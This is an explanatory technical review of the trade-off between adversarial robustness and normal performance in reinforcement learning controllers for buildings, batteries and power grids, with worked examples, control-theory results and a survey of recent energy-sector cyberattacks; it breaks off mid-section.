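# The cost of adversarial robustness in reinforcement learning controllers for energy systems and buildings

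## What does a learned controller do in a building or a power grid, and how can an attacker disturb it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers have used it to schedule batteries, run heating and cooling, hold the voltage steady on local power lines and reroute power through high-voltage grids. The resulting controller is usually a neural network, and small, carefully chosen errors in a neural network's input can change its output a great deal. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep performing well under that kind of interference.

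Engineers can train a controller to withstand interference, but the hardened controller often runs the equipment less efficiently when nobody interferes. This loss of efficiency is the cost of adversarial robustness. It varies widely between experiments, and in some work on power grids the hardened controller did better than the unhardened one even without interference.

### Learning to run a battery

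In a house with solar panels and a battery, a controller can decide once an hour whether the battery should charge or discharge, and how fast. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) uses such a house in LF Energy's *CityLearn*, an open-source simulator of building districts that draws on recorded energy data.

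The *state* is everything about the house and its surroundings that affects what happens next. The *observation* is the part of the state that the controller receives as readings. In the simulated house it consists of 31 numbers, including the outdoor temperature, humidity, sunlight and electricity price, each with forecasts 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead, as well as the household's load, the output of the panels and the charge left in the battery. The *action* is how much to charge or discharge the battery. After each action the controller receives a *reward*, a single number such as the negative of the hour's electricity bill. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns an observation into an action.

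The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, a bundle of five things:

$$(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of possible states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the house moves to state $s'$ when the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the discounted sum of all rewards to come:

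$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

A controller needs to maximize the return to make good use of a battery. Suppose it buys 2 kWh at night for 10 cents per kWh and uses them in the evening, when the price is 40 cents. The night-time reward is 20 cents worse than with an idle battery, and the evening reward is 80 cents better. A controller that maximized only the next reward would never charge from the grid. The choice of $\gamma$ matters for the same reason. With hourly steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 24 hours away keeps about 79% of its weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it keeps 8%, so tomorrow's price peak barely affects the return.

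The Markov assumption is that the current state contains everything from the past that matters. Buildings meet it only roughly because sensors capture only part of the heat stored in the walls and pipes, according to the review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026). Designers therefore feed the policy older measurements, calendar information and forecasts, which improves control but gives an attacker more numbers to falsify.

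Most controllers train in a simulator because trial and error in an occupied house would be expensive and uncomfortable. The CityLearn simulator has a backup controller that meets the building's loads and keeps its occupants comfortable whatever the learned policy does, so a bad battery decision there only increases consumption or peak demand.

### Four jobs for a learned controller

In heating and cooling, the learned policy usually sits above the ordinary thermostat loops and sets their targets, such as a room temperature, a water temperature or an airflow. A good action keeps people comfortable for the least money, for instance by cooling an office before the afternoon price rise. A typical reward is

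$$r_t = -\Big[\, w_E \, c_t P_t \, \Delta t \; + \; w_C \sum_{z} d_{z,t} \Big]$$

where $c_t$ is the electricity price, $P_t$ the power the equipment draws, $\Delta t$ the length of the step, and $d_{z,t}$ the number of degrees by which room or zone $z$ lies outside its comfort band. The weights $w_E$ and $w_C$ fix the exchange rate between money and discomfort. Training maximises the formula exactly as the designer wrote it, so a careless weighting produces a cheap building that nobody wants to sit in.

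Scheduling batteries is harder for a district than for one house, because a grid operator cares about the district's total consumption, its highest peak and how steeply its demand climbs. If every battery charges during the same cheap hour, the district gets a new peak. *CityLearn v2* (Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes this risk for all such equipment. A good action for one house therefore depends partly on what its neighbours are doing.

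In voltage regulation, the controller works on the local network that connects homes to the grid, where solar panels tend to push the voltage up at midday and evening demand pulls it down. It can adjust the electronics that connect solar panels to the grid, switch capacitors, change the ratio of a transformer or use a battery. A good action keeps the voltage at every point within its permitted band without wearing out the switches. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) uses a standard test network of 123 connection points with twenty solar installations, and each run lasts 24 steps.

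In grid switching, operators of the high-voltage network reroute power by changing which lines connect to each other inside a substation. A good action relieves an overloaded line without the operator having to pay a power plant to change its output. In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE launched a competition, Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), to find out whether reinforcement learning could help. According to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the hope was that it would find cheap options that human operators overlook. A later benchmark, *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), divides the work among several agents, each responsible for some of the substations or generators, because real grids are often run that way.

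Conventional controllers already do all of these jobs. Rule-based control follows a list of if-then instructions, while model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the building or grid to plan some hours ahead and replans at every step. Either can serve as a fallback controller, which would run if someone switched off the learned policy. They can be hard to beat. Climate Change AI's *Using Reinforcement Learning to Improve Energy Management for Grid-Interactive Buildings* describes a test on nine simulated buildings in which two learned controllers beat a rule-based one with default settings, but neither beat the same kind of rule-based controller after careful tuning.

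Most experiments in this literature use one of three training algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return from each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly from its latest experience and limits how much each update can change it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses older experience and adds a bonus for varied actions, which keeps the controller exploring.

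DQN needs a *discrete* action set, a finite list such as "charge at full power, charge at half power, do nothing". SAC in its usual form works with *continuous* actions, any value between full discharge and full charge. PPO handles both. In the battery experiments of Broda-Milian and colleagues, the choice between discrete and continuous actions greatly affected how much harm false readings could do.

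### What an attacker can change

A threat model specifies what an attacker can change, what they know and how often they attack. Without one, the claim that a controller is robust has no definite meaning.

Falsified observations are the most studied case in buildings. The attacker alters readings on their way to the policy and leaves the house itself alone:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t + \delta_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the true observation, $\delta_t$ the attacker's change and $a_t$ the resulting action. The battery, the weather and the bill all follow the true state. If the attacker lowers the price reading at seven in the evening, the policy may charge the battery at the most expensive hour of the day, which would have been sensible at the reported price. Broda-Milian and colleagues argue that altering observations takes less access than seizing the controller and can also hide the cause of the damage.

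An attacker can instead leave the readings alone and alter the action, so that an instruction to discharge reaches the battery as an instruction to charge. The policy can correct for this only at the next step, when the readings show a charge level that the action it chose should not have produced.

In power grids, researchers more often study changes to the physical system. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan and colleagues (2021) let a simulated adversary disconnect a power line every 50 steps, and tested agents that had placed first or third in the 2020 L2RPN contests. On their scale, an agent scores 0 if it does nothing when there is no attack, and 100 if it fully optimises the flow of power. In the notation above, the adversary changes $P$, the rule by which the grid moves from one state to the next. The readings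 stay accurate, so the policy has a chance to notice the missing line and respond. Storms and equipment faults also disconnect lines, so an operator would want this protection even without attackers.

Poisoning attacks corrupt the data a controller is trained on, so they do their harm before it starts work. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) groups earlier research by whether the attacker tampers with the recorded rewards, the actions or the behaviour of the training environment. In *Adversarial poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning-driven energy pricing*, Gunn and colleagues (2022) showed that altering data from a small fraction of the controllers in a microgrid, a small local power network, could greatly slow the learning of an agent that sets energy prices there. Larger changes to the data could make the agent run at a loss, while households paid more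 and used their batteries less. Their defence discards the training records that most influence each update.

### Access and the perturbation budget

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the controller's internal parameters and calculate which direction to change each of the 31 readings to move the action most. In a black-box attack, the parameters stay hidden, and the attacker has to rely on weaker information, such as past readings and the actions that followed them. White-box access is a strong assumption for a real building. Broda-Milian and colleagues adopt it because the damage from the strongest available attack gives designers a rough upper bound on the risk of running an unprotected controller, though someone may later invent a stronger attack.

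The perturbation budget, usually written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), caps the change to each reading. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write the attacker's problem as a search for the false input $x'$ that changes the network's output the most while staying within the budget:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon$$

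The network is $f$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two outputs are. In most of the energy experiments, the limit applies to each reading separately.

Designers usually rescale readings before they feed them to a network, so epsilon is rarely in units that a building manager would recognise. If a designer rescales an outdoor thermometer's range of 0 to 40 °C to run from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.05 allows a shift of 2 °C, and a true 21 °C can appear as anything from 19 to 23 °C. The same epsilon allows an error of five percentage points in the battery's charge level, or 2 cents in a price that ranges from 10 to 50 cents. A room under a simple on/off thermostat swings by at least 1.1 °C in normal operation, so an indoor reading that is wrong by that much would not look odd. The voltage study uses a limit of 0.1, which is meant to challenge the controller without producing unrealistic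 readings. The error that 0.1 allows depends on the scale of each reading, so two papers with the same epsilon may be testing very different attacks.

### Clean performance and what hardening takes from it

*Clean performance* is how well a controller does when nobody interferes with it. Some authors call it nominal or natural performance. *Performance under attack* is how well it does against a stated attack, and the "worst case" in an experiment is the lowest score over all the attacks that the researchers tried. The *clean cost* of hardening compares two controllers that share the same training and test conditions:

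$$\text{clean cost} = J(\pi_{\text{standard}}) - J(\pi_{\text{hardened}})$$

where $J$ is clean performance. *Adversarial regret* concerns a single controller. It is the performance that the controller loses under attack, measured against its own clean performance.

Suppose a standard battery controller cuts a household's bill by 20% on ordinary days, and under a certain attack pushes the bill 10% above what it would be with no battery control at all. A hardened version saves 16% on ordinary days and 8% under the same attack. The clean cost is 4 percentage points. The standard controller's regret is 30 points and the hardened one's is 8. The household pays the 4 points every ordinary day and collects the benefit only when somebody attacks. (CityLearn's own scores run the other way, with lower numbers for better control, so the signs flip.)

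If hardening a learned controller reduces its savings by 4 percentage points when there is no attack, that loss is acceptable when the fallback controller saves 5%. But when a well-tuned set of rules already saves 17%, the loss eliminates the learned controller's advantage, and with it the reason to install one.

### Attackers, faulty sensors and heat waves

Sensors make errors on their own, but an attacker can choose the direction of each error. If a policy added up its 31 readings with equal weights, and each reading carried an error of size $\varepsilon$ with a random sign, most errors would cancel and the total would typically shift by about $\sqrt{31}\,\varepsilon$, or $5.6\,\varepsilon$. An attacker who picked every sign would shift it by $31\,\varepsilon$. A neural network is more complicated, but for small changes it behaves approximately like a weighted sum. A controller that copes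 well with random noise may therefore still fail against deliberate changes of the same size. Schott and colleagues similarly judge that adding noise during training helps against ordinary uncertainty but usually does little to prepare a controller for a specific attack.

Unusual weather poses a different problem from falsified readings. In a record heat wave, every reading may be accurate and consistent with the others, but the policy may respond badly because its training included no such day. Researchers call this mismatch between training and real conditions the reality gap. A falsified reading can occur on an ordinary afternoon, with the house in a state that was common in training. A controller may handle either situation well and the other badly, so it has to be clear which one a test covers.

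### Learned controllers and energy cyberattacks in 2025 and 2026

Learned controllers are still rare outside simulators. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* cites an earlier survey by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of the building studies it reviewed had been tested in a real building. For homes, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, counted a total of 43 days of earlier published field tests. They then ran a learned controller and a model predictive controller for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, the learned controller reduced the heat pump's energy use by 20.9% and the model predictive controller by 18.1%. The margins of error (2.6 to 38.3% and 4.4 to 30.9%) are too wide to tell which saved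 more. The occupants complained of discomfort three times under the learned controller.

Grid operators mostly present machine learning as a way to advise staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes tools that give operators recommendations in real time. Jan Viebahn, lead data scientist at the grid operator TenneT, told VU Amsterdam that the company is developing a control room that combines human and computer intelligence. The programme of an LF Energy (2026) summit in September included a session on learned agents that work out how to reroute power after a fault, also as decision support. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, with partner agencies from Britain, Germany and other countries, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in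 operational technology*, which advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and to keep a way of reverting to conventional automation or manual control. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that energy companies name a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to wider use of AI, and that worries about cybersecurity also hold it back.

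Cyberattacks on energy utilities tripled in four years, according to the IEA's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres* (2025). On 29 December 2025 attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, says the grid company lost remote control of the wind and solar farms, though they kept producing electricity, and security software blocked the attack on the plant. In August 2026 CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that attackers had also hit a second, smaller plant in December 2025, shutting down a steam turbine but not interrupting the heat supply. Britain and the EU have attributed the attack on Poland's grid to Russia's security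 service, the FSB, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026).

The attackers at the wind and solar sites damaged device software and deleted files, which is much cruder than shifting a temperature reading by 2 °C. The Polish attacks are good evidence that hostile groups can reach energy equipment and want to break it, but weak evidence about how often anyone will try to mislead a learned controller. Less is public about a small British generator that went offline for four days in July 2026 after a cyberattack that press reports link to Iran. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) quotes a former government security adviser who noted that nothing had come out about how the attackers did it.

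## Why should protection against attack cost anything in normal operation?

A standard controller treats each sensor reading as exact, but a hardened controller has to choose an action that is acceptable for every state the system might actually be in, given that reading. Such an action is seldom the best one for any of those states. In normal operation the sensors are accurate, so the hardened controller misses savings it could have made by relying on them more.

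Suppose a cooling controller saves money by letting an office warm up to its comfort limit of 26 °C. If an attacker can make the thermometer read 2 °C too low, a room that reads 26 °C may really be at 28 °C, so a hardened controller has to start cooling at a reading of 24 °C. When there is no attack, this keeps the room 2 °C cooler than necessary.

### The standard and the robust objective

Ordinary training maximises the expected return $G_t$:

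$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t\,], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, add an attacker $\nu$ who replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, from a permitted set $B(s)$. The set might contain every reading within epsilon of the truth. The robust objective is the highest return that the policy can guarantee against all such attackers:

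$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t\,], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \quad \nu(s)\in B(s)$$

The designer commits to a policy first, and the attacker then picks the false readings that hurt that policy most.

When there is no attack, no policy can outperform one that maximises the standard objective, by definition, so a hardened policy can at best match it. If a hardened controller does better on ordinary days in an experiment, either the standard controller's training fell short of the optimum or the test conditions differed from the training conditions.

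### A battery and two prices

Suppose the electricity price is equally likely to be low or high in each hour. Charging the battery earns 4 euros in a low-price hour and loses 6 euros in a high-price hour. Idling earns nothing. The controller receives one reading, "low" or "high", and the attacker can flip it.

A controller that follows the reading earns 4 euros in half the hours and nothing in the rest, so it averages 2 euros per hour. If an attacker flips every reading, the controller idles through the cheap hours and charges in the expensive ones, losing an average of 3 euros per hour.

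| Rule | Average per hour, no attack | Average per hour, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Charge whenever the reading is low | 2 | −3 |
| Charge on half of the low readings | 1 | −1.5 |
| Always charge | −1 | −1 |
| Always idle | 0 | 0 |

Always idling is the best of these rules in the worst case, and a short calculation shows that nothing beats it. Let the controller charge with probability $p$ on a low reading and $q$ on a high one. Its clean earnings are $2p - 3q$. In a cheap hour, the attacker shows whichever reading makes charging less likely, and in an expensive hour whichever makes it more likely. The worst-case earnings are therefore

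$$2\min(p,q) - 3\max(p,q),$$

which is never above zero. The robust objective selects the idle battery, and the clean cost is the full 2 euros per hour. Hardening has driven at least one controller in the building experiments to much the same answer, doing nothing.

A designer who wants a compromise should keep $q$ at zero and lower $p$. Cutting $p$ by 0.1 gives up 0.20 euros of earnings without an attack and saves 0.30 under attack, whereas raising $q$ by 0.1 gives up 0.30 to save 0.20. With $q = 0$, the controller earns $2p$ without an attack and $-3p$ under attack, so the trade-off curve is a straight line from (2, −3) to (0, 0). Each euro of earnings given up without an attack reduces the loss under attack by 1.50 euros, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur.

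The clean cost here equals the value of the price sensor. An attacker who can set the reading freely could make it "low" in every hour, so it would contain no information. No policy can therefore guarantee more than the best policy without a price sensor, which is to idle.

### When a false reading costs nothing to guard against

Most attackers in the energy experiments can change readings only slightly, so they cannot make a high price look low. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 50 cents per kWh, stored energy will be worth 25 cents per kWh later, and the attacker can shift the price reading by at most 2 cents (an epsilon of 0.05).

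The standard controller charges whenever the price reading is below 25 cents. The attacker can change that decision only when the true price is between 23 and 27 cents, which happens in a tenth of the hours, and a wrong decision then costs at most 2 cents per kWh. Constant attack therefore reduces the controller's earnings by only about 3.6%. Lowering the threshold to 24 cents would prevent some bad purchases, but it would let the attacker block good purchases worth more in total. The standard rule is already the most robust one, so hardening the controller does not reduce its earnings in normal operation.

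Protection against false readings worsens normal operation only if a false reading can make two states that call for different actions look alike, and if the wrong action is much worse than the right one. The office thermometer example meets both conditions because the comfort limit is strict. For a battery, the loss depends largely on whether prices cluster at two distant levels or near the break-even point.

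A neural network can also fail under small perturbations because its output may swing between charging and discharging when readings that hardly matter change slightly. Smoothing out those swings need not lose any useful information.

### How much return can false readings take away?

In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is best without an attacker earns no reward when the attacker swaps the readings, while a policy that acts at random still earns some. The random policy ignores its readings, so swapping them does not affect it.

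They also prove that in some problems a randomised policy beats every deterministic one, because an attacker can choose which reading the policy responds to but not the outcome of its random choice. Ordinary Markov decision processes never require randomness. In some problems, no single policy is best from every starting state, so a designer has to choose which states to protect.

Their most practical result limits the damage. If $V_\pi(s)$ is the return from state $s$ without an attacker and $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ is the return under the strongest permitted one, then

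$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha \,\max_{s}\,\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\, \pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big)$$

The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is 0 if the policy chooses its actions with the same probabilities at the true and the false reading, and 1 if it never chooses the same action at both. In the two-price example it equals $p$, and the adversarial regret is $5p$ euros per hour. A policy that depends less on its readings loses less when an attacker falsifies them, but it also gains less from accurate readings.

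The guarantee is too loose to use as a forecast. Its constant is $\alpha = 2\,[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest possible reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no attack could change the return by more than 200 times that reward. The guarantee therefore improves on this limit only if the action probabilities shift by less than about 1%. Zhang and colleagues used it mainly as a reason to penalise such shifts during training.

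### When the attacker pushes the equipment

Control engineers have a more exact theory for linear systems with quadratic costs, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, and the cost grows with the square of any deviation. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, study the system

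$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t + \delta_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the action, $w_t$ random noise and $\delta_t$ a push chosen by an attacker. The controller pays $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$ at each step. The attacker knows everything that has happened so far and can use a limited average power. In this model the readings are accurate and the attacker disturbs the equipment itself, much as a line outage disturbs a power grid.

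The simplest case is a hot water tank with a single temperature. Let $x$ be the deviation from the target, and let the controller correct a fraction $k$ of it at each step. The cost of a step is $x^2 + (kx)^2$, the squared deviation plus the squared correction. With random noise of variance 1, the average cost per step is $(1+k^2)/(1-(1-k)^2)$. An attacker does the most harm by pushing steadily in one direction, because the effect accumulates, whereas random disturbances partly cancel. This push causes a cost of $(1+k^2)/k^2$ per unit of the attacker's power, for $k$ up to 1.

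| Share of the deviation corrected each step | Average cost under noise | Cost per unit of attack | Change from the standard controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 (standard optimum) | 1.62 | 3.62 | – |
| 0.70 | 1.64 | 3.04 | +1% clean, −16% attacked |
| 0.80 | 1.71 | 2.56 | +6% clean, −29% attacked |
| 0.90 | 1.83 | 2.23 | +13% clean, −38% attacked |
| 1.00 (most robust) | 2.00 | 2.00 | +24% clean, −45% attacked |

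The first small step toward robustness adds little to the clean cost, while the last adds a lot. The clean cost has a smooth minimum at the standard optimum, so a small change in $k$ hardly raises it but immediately reduces the damage from an attack. For the two-price battery, even a small first step lowers earnings in proportion to its size, because earnings rise linearly with $p$ and are highest at the end of its range.

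The hardened tank controller also responds *more* strongly to its thermometer than the standard controller does. Its readings are accurate, so lost information cannot explain why it performs worse in normal operation. It performs worse because it makes corrections that ordinary noise does not justify. Hardening one controller against false readings and another against physical disturbances may therefore change their sensor responses in opposite directions.

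For systems with many variables, Lee and colleagues replace the cap on the attacker's power with a charge of $\lambda^2$ per unit (they write $\gamma$, the usual letter for the discount factor). The best controller is then

$$u_t = K x_t, \qquad K = -(R + B^\top M B)^{-1} B^\top M A, \qquad M = P + P(\lambda^2 I - P)^{-1} P$$

The matrix $P$ gives the future cost of starting from any state, and is found by solving a Riccati equation, a standard matrix equation in control. The ordinary controller has the same form, with its own $P$ in place of $M$. Because $M$ is larger than $P$, the hardened controller assigns a higher future cost to every deviation. As $\lambda$ grows, the attacker's best disturbance shrinks to zero and the formula approaches the ordinary controller. For the tank, $\lambda^2 = 5$ gives $k \approx 0.72$.

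The algorithm finds the controller for a given attack power by searching for the matching $\lambda$. The resulting controller depends on how strong the ordinary noise is, whereas the standard controller's gain does not.

### Which plants should pay most?

Lee and colleagues prove an upper and a lower limit on the extra clean cost of the hardened controller. Leaving out constants that depend on the plant, the extra cost lies between

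$$\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\eta^2}{\lambda^4} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\lambda^4\,\nu}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the noise. The gain $K$ moves away from its standard value in proportion to $1/\lambda^2$, and the clean cost rises with the square of that movement, which gives the fourth power. Halving $\lambda$ makes the extra cost roughly sixteen times larger.

The quantities $\nu$ and $\eta$ both come from a controllability gramian, a matrix that records how far inputs can push the system in each direction over time:

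$$W = BB^\top + (AB)(AB)^\top + (A^2B)(A^2B)^\top + \cdots$$

$\nu$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose inputs are the control actions, and it measures the controller's influence in the direction where it is weakest. $\eta$ is the largest singular value of a similar matrix, with the disturbances as the inputs and the standard controller running. A plant has a high clean cost if disturbances affect it strongly, and may also have one if the controller has little influence over part of it.

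By this reasoning, robustness should reduce normal performance more when a room is heated through a thick concrete floor than when it is heated by blowing in warm air. Sunlight and open windows change the room's temperature quickly, but the controller can respond only through a floor that takes hours to warm up. On a local power line, protecting the far end should reduce performance a lot if it has many solar panels but no equipment that the controller can adjust. Protecting a battery's charge level should reduce performance only a little, since the controller changes it directly.

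Lee and colleagues tested how controllability affects this trade-off in a system with two linked variables. The controller acts on one variable, which then moves the other at a rate $\rho$. They designed controllers for attack powers between 0 and 0.1, then plotted each controller's cost without an attack against its cost under an attack of power 0.1. As $\rho$ fell, the trade-off curve moved up and became wider, so the hardened controller gave up more performance in normal operation. As $\rho$ rose from 0.3 to 1.2, the gap between the standard and hardened controllers narrowed steadily. The costs stopped improving beyond a certain $\rho$, because a stronger link also passes on more of the disturbance.

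Limited sensing can also widen the trade-off between normal performance and robustness. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to controllers that must infer the state from incomplete measurements, which the attacker may also alter. Observability is how well the measurements reveal the state. When only the first variable of the two-variable system was measured, poor observability widened the trade-off, and adding poor controllability widened it further. A building with one thermostat for several rooms and no sensor in its walls has poor observability and poor controllability.

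The limits are rough. For a single-variable estimation problem, the lower limit stayed close to the true cost gap, but the upper limit was several orders of magnitude too high. The 2022 limits also require $\lambda$ to be large enough, so they cover mild hardening better than extreme hardening.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove a related trade-off for controllers that estimate the state from a complex sensor, such as a camera, using a map learned from data. An estimator tuned for the highest accuracy on its training data performs poorly when the real sensor's errors differ from those in that data. Training on more varied data makes the estimator robust but less accurate in normal conditions.

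### Average and worst-case control

Engineers had studied the same conflict for decades before researchers examined it in learned controllers. $H_2$ control minimises the average cost under random disturbances, and $H_\infty$ control minimises the largest cost that any disturbance of limited energy can cause. Mixed $H_2/H_\infty$ control minimises the average cost while capping the worst case. Lee and colleagues' hardened controller belongs to the $H_\infty$ family, with $\lambda$ as the cap.

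Malik, Kargin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control*, computed the best possible trade-off between average and worst-case performance for benchmark models of a chemical reactor and an aircraft.

| Controller | Reactor, average | Reactor, worst case | Aircraft, average | Aircraft, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H_2$ | 6.06 | 14.01 | 54.28 | 81.31 |
| Mixed, loose cap | 6.17 | 12 | 54.94 | 68 |
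| Mixed, tight cap | 9.2 | 10 | 57.92 | 60 |
| $H_\infty$ | 9.94 | 9.94 | 58.94 | 58.94 |

In the reactor, a 2% rise in the average reduces the worst case by 14%. Reducing the worst case further, from 12 to 10, raises the average by another 49%. Using the most robust controller raises the average by 9% for the aircraft and 64% for the reactor. A figure for the cost of robustness therefore means little unless it specifies the plant and the point on the curve.

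Pai, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H∞ Control*, found the same pattern in a three-variable example. When their norms are converted to quadratic costs, raising the average cost by 0.6% reduces the worst case by 16%, but reducing the worst case by 59% requires raising the average cost by 64%. Their method minimises an upper bound on the average cost, so the true minimum could be slightly lower.

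Robust controllers do not always perform worse in normal operation. Lee and colleagues compared four controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747. Under purely random noise, the $H_2$ controller was best and the adversarially robust one was close behind, but when the average of the noise drifted slowly up and down, the adversarially robust controller performed best. In 2023, Lee and colleagues used a simplified linear model to design controllers for a pole balanced on a cart, then tested them without an attacker in a simulation with the full nonlinear physics. The robust controller did much better than the standard one, which was optimal only for the simplified model. Real buildings always differ somewhat from their simulators, so a robust controller could perform better there too.

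### From linear plants to neural networks

The loss-of-information argument applies to any policy, including a neural network, because it depends only on the information in the readings. The linear results apply less directly to neural networks.

The energy experiments differ from the theory in both their plants and their attacks. Batteries fill up, switches are either open or closed, and a comfort band adds no penalty until the temperature leaves it. A smooth quadratic cost has none of these features, and its smoothness is why the first bit of robustness adds so little to clean cost. The upper limit on clean cost also assumes that the controller can steer every variable, but a battery controller cannot influence the weather or the electricity price, which account for most of its readings. Lee and colleagues limit the attack's average power over time, so the attacker can concentrate it in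 one large push, whereas the energy experiments mostly limit the change to each reading at each step.

The worst case is also harder to find for a neural network than in the linear problem, where a formula gives the strongest attack. Researchers can only report the worst result among the attacks they tried, so the network may be less robust than it appears.

Training is the other large difference. Pai and colleagues prove that, in their linear setting, any point where the gradient of the mixed cost is zero is a global optimum. A gradient method that settles at such a point has found the best controller, and any clean performance it gives up is due to the robustness it was designed for. Neural networks have no such guarantee. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that perturbations compound over a run, and that overly strong attacks during training can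 make the task effectively unsolvable and destroy the signal the policy learns from. Hardening can also improve clean performance. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work in which a penalty on abrupt changes in the policy improved both clean performance and robustness, and Zhang and colleagues saw clean gains in several of their ten test environments. Part of the clean performance loss measured in a neural network may therefore come from how it was trained.

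## Is the cost unavoidable, or a product of how controllers are trained?

Some of the loss in performance without an attack is unavoidable, and some comes from how the controller is trained. If false readings can hide which action is best, even a perfectly trained controller may have to give up some of that performance to be robust. If they cannot, the best controller without an attack is also the best one under attack, and any loss comes from training that settled on a worse controller. In experiments on simulated robots, most of the loss from plain adversarial training was avoidable.

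### A problem with no best policy

Zhang and colleagues describe the attacked controller's task as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*:

$$(S, A, B, P, R, \gamma)$$

It is the ordinary decision process plus the permitted set $B(s)$ of false readings for each state.

For a fixed policy, finding the strongest attacker is an ordinary decision problem. The attacker's actions are the false reports, and its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. A strongest attacker therefore always exists, and researchers can train one with the same algorithms they use to train controllers.

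The ideal policy $\pi^*$ would do at least as well as every other policy from every state, with each policy facing its own strongest attacker:

$$\tilde V_{\pi^*}(s) \ge \tilde V_{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } \pi$$

Without an attacker, such a policy always exists. Zhang and colleagues proved with their three-state example that it does not always exist under attack. The states form a ring, and in each one the controller can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3. With $\gamma = 0.99$, earning 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100. The attacker can report any state to the controller at any time.

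| Policy | Return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard optimum, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard optimum, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay half the time, whatever the reading | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay 90% of the time, whatever the reading | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Stay 99% of the time, whatever the reading | 43 | 85 | 71 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Because the attacker can report any state, a policy earns 100 from states 2 and 3 under attack only if it stays whatever state is reported. That policy also stays in state 1, where staying earns nothing. Flipping a coin earns 50 from state 1, so no policy is best from all three states.

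A designer can largely get around this by averaging the return over the starting states and maximising that single score. With equal weights, always staying averages 67 under attack, the highest such figure in the table. It also averages 67 on ordinary days, against 100 for the standard optimum, so protection lowers the clean return by a third.

### When no permitted error changes the best action

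The attacker in the ring can report anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, studied attackers who can only make small changes. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The *intrinsic neighbourhood* of a state contains the nearby states that share its best action:

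$$B^*_\varepsilon(s) = \{\, s' : \|s'-s\|\le\varepsilon,\;\; \arg\max_a Q^*(s',a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \,\}$$
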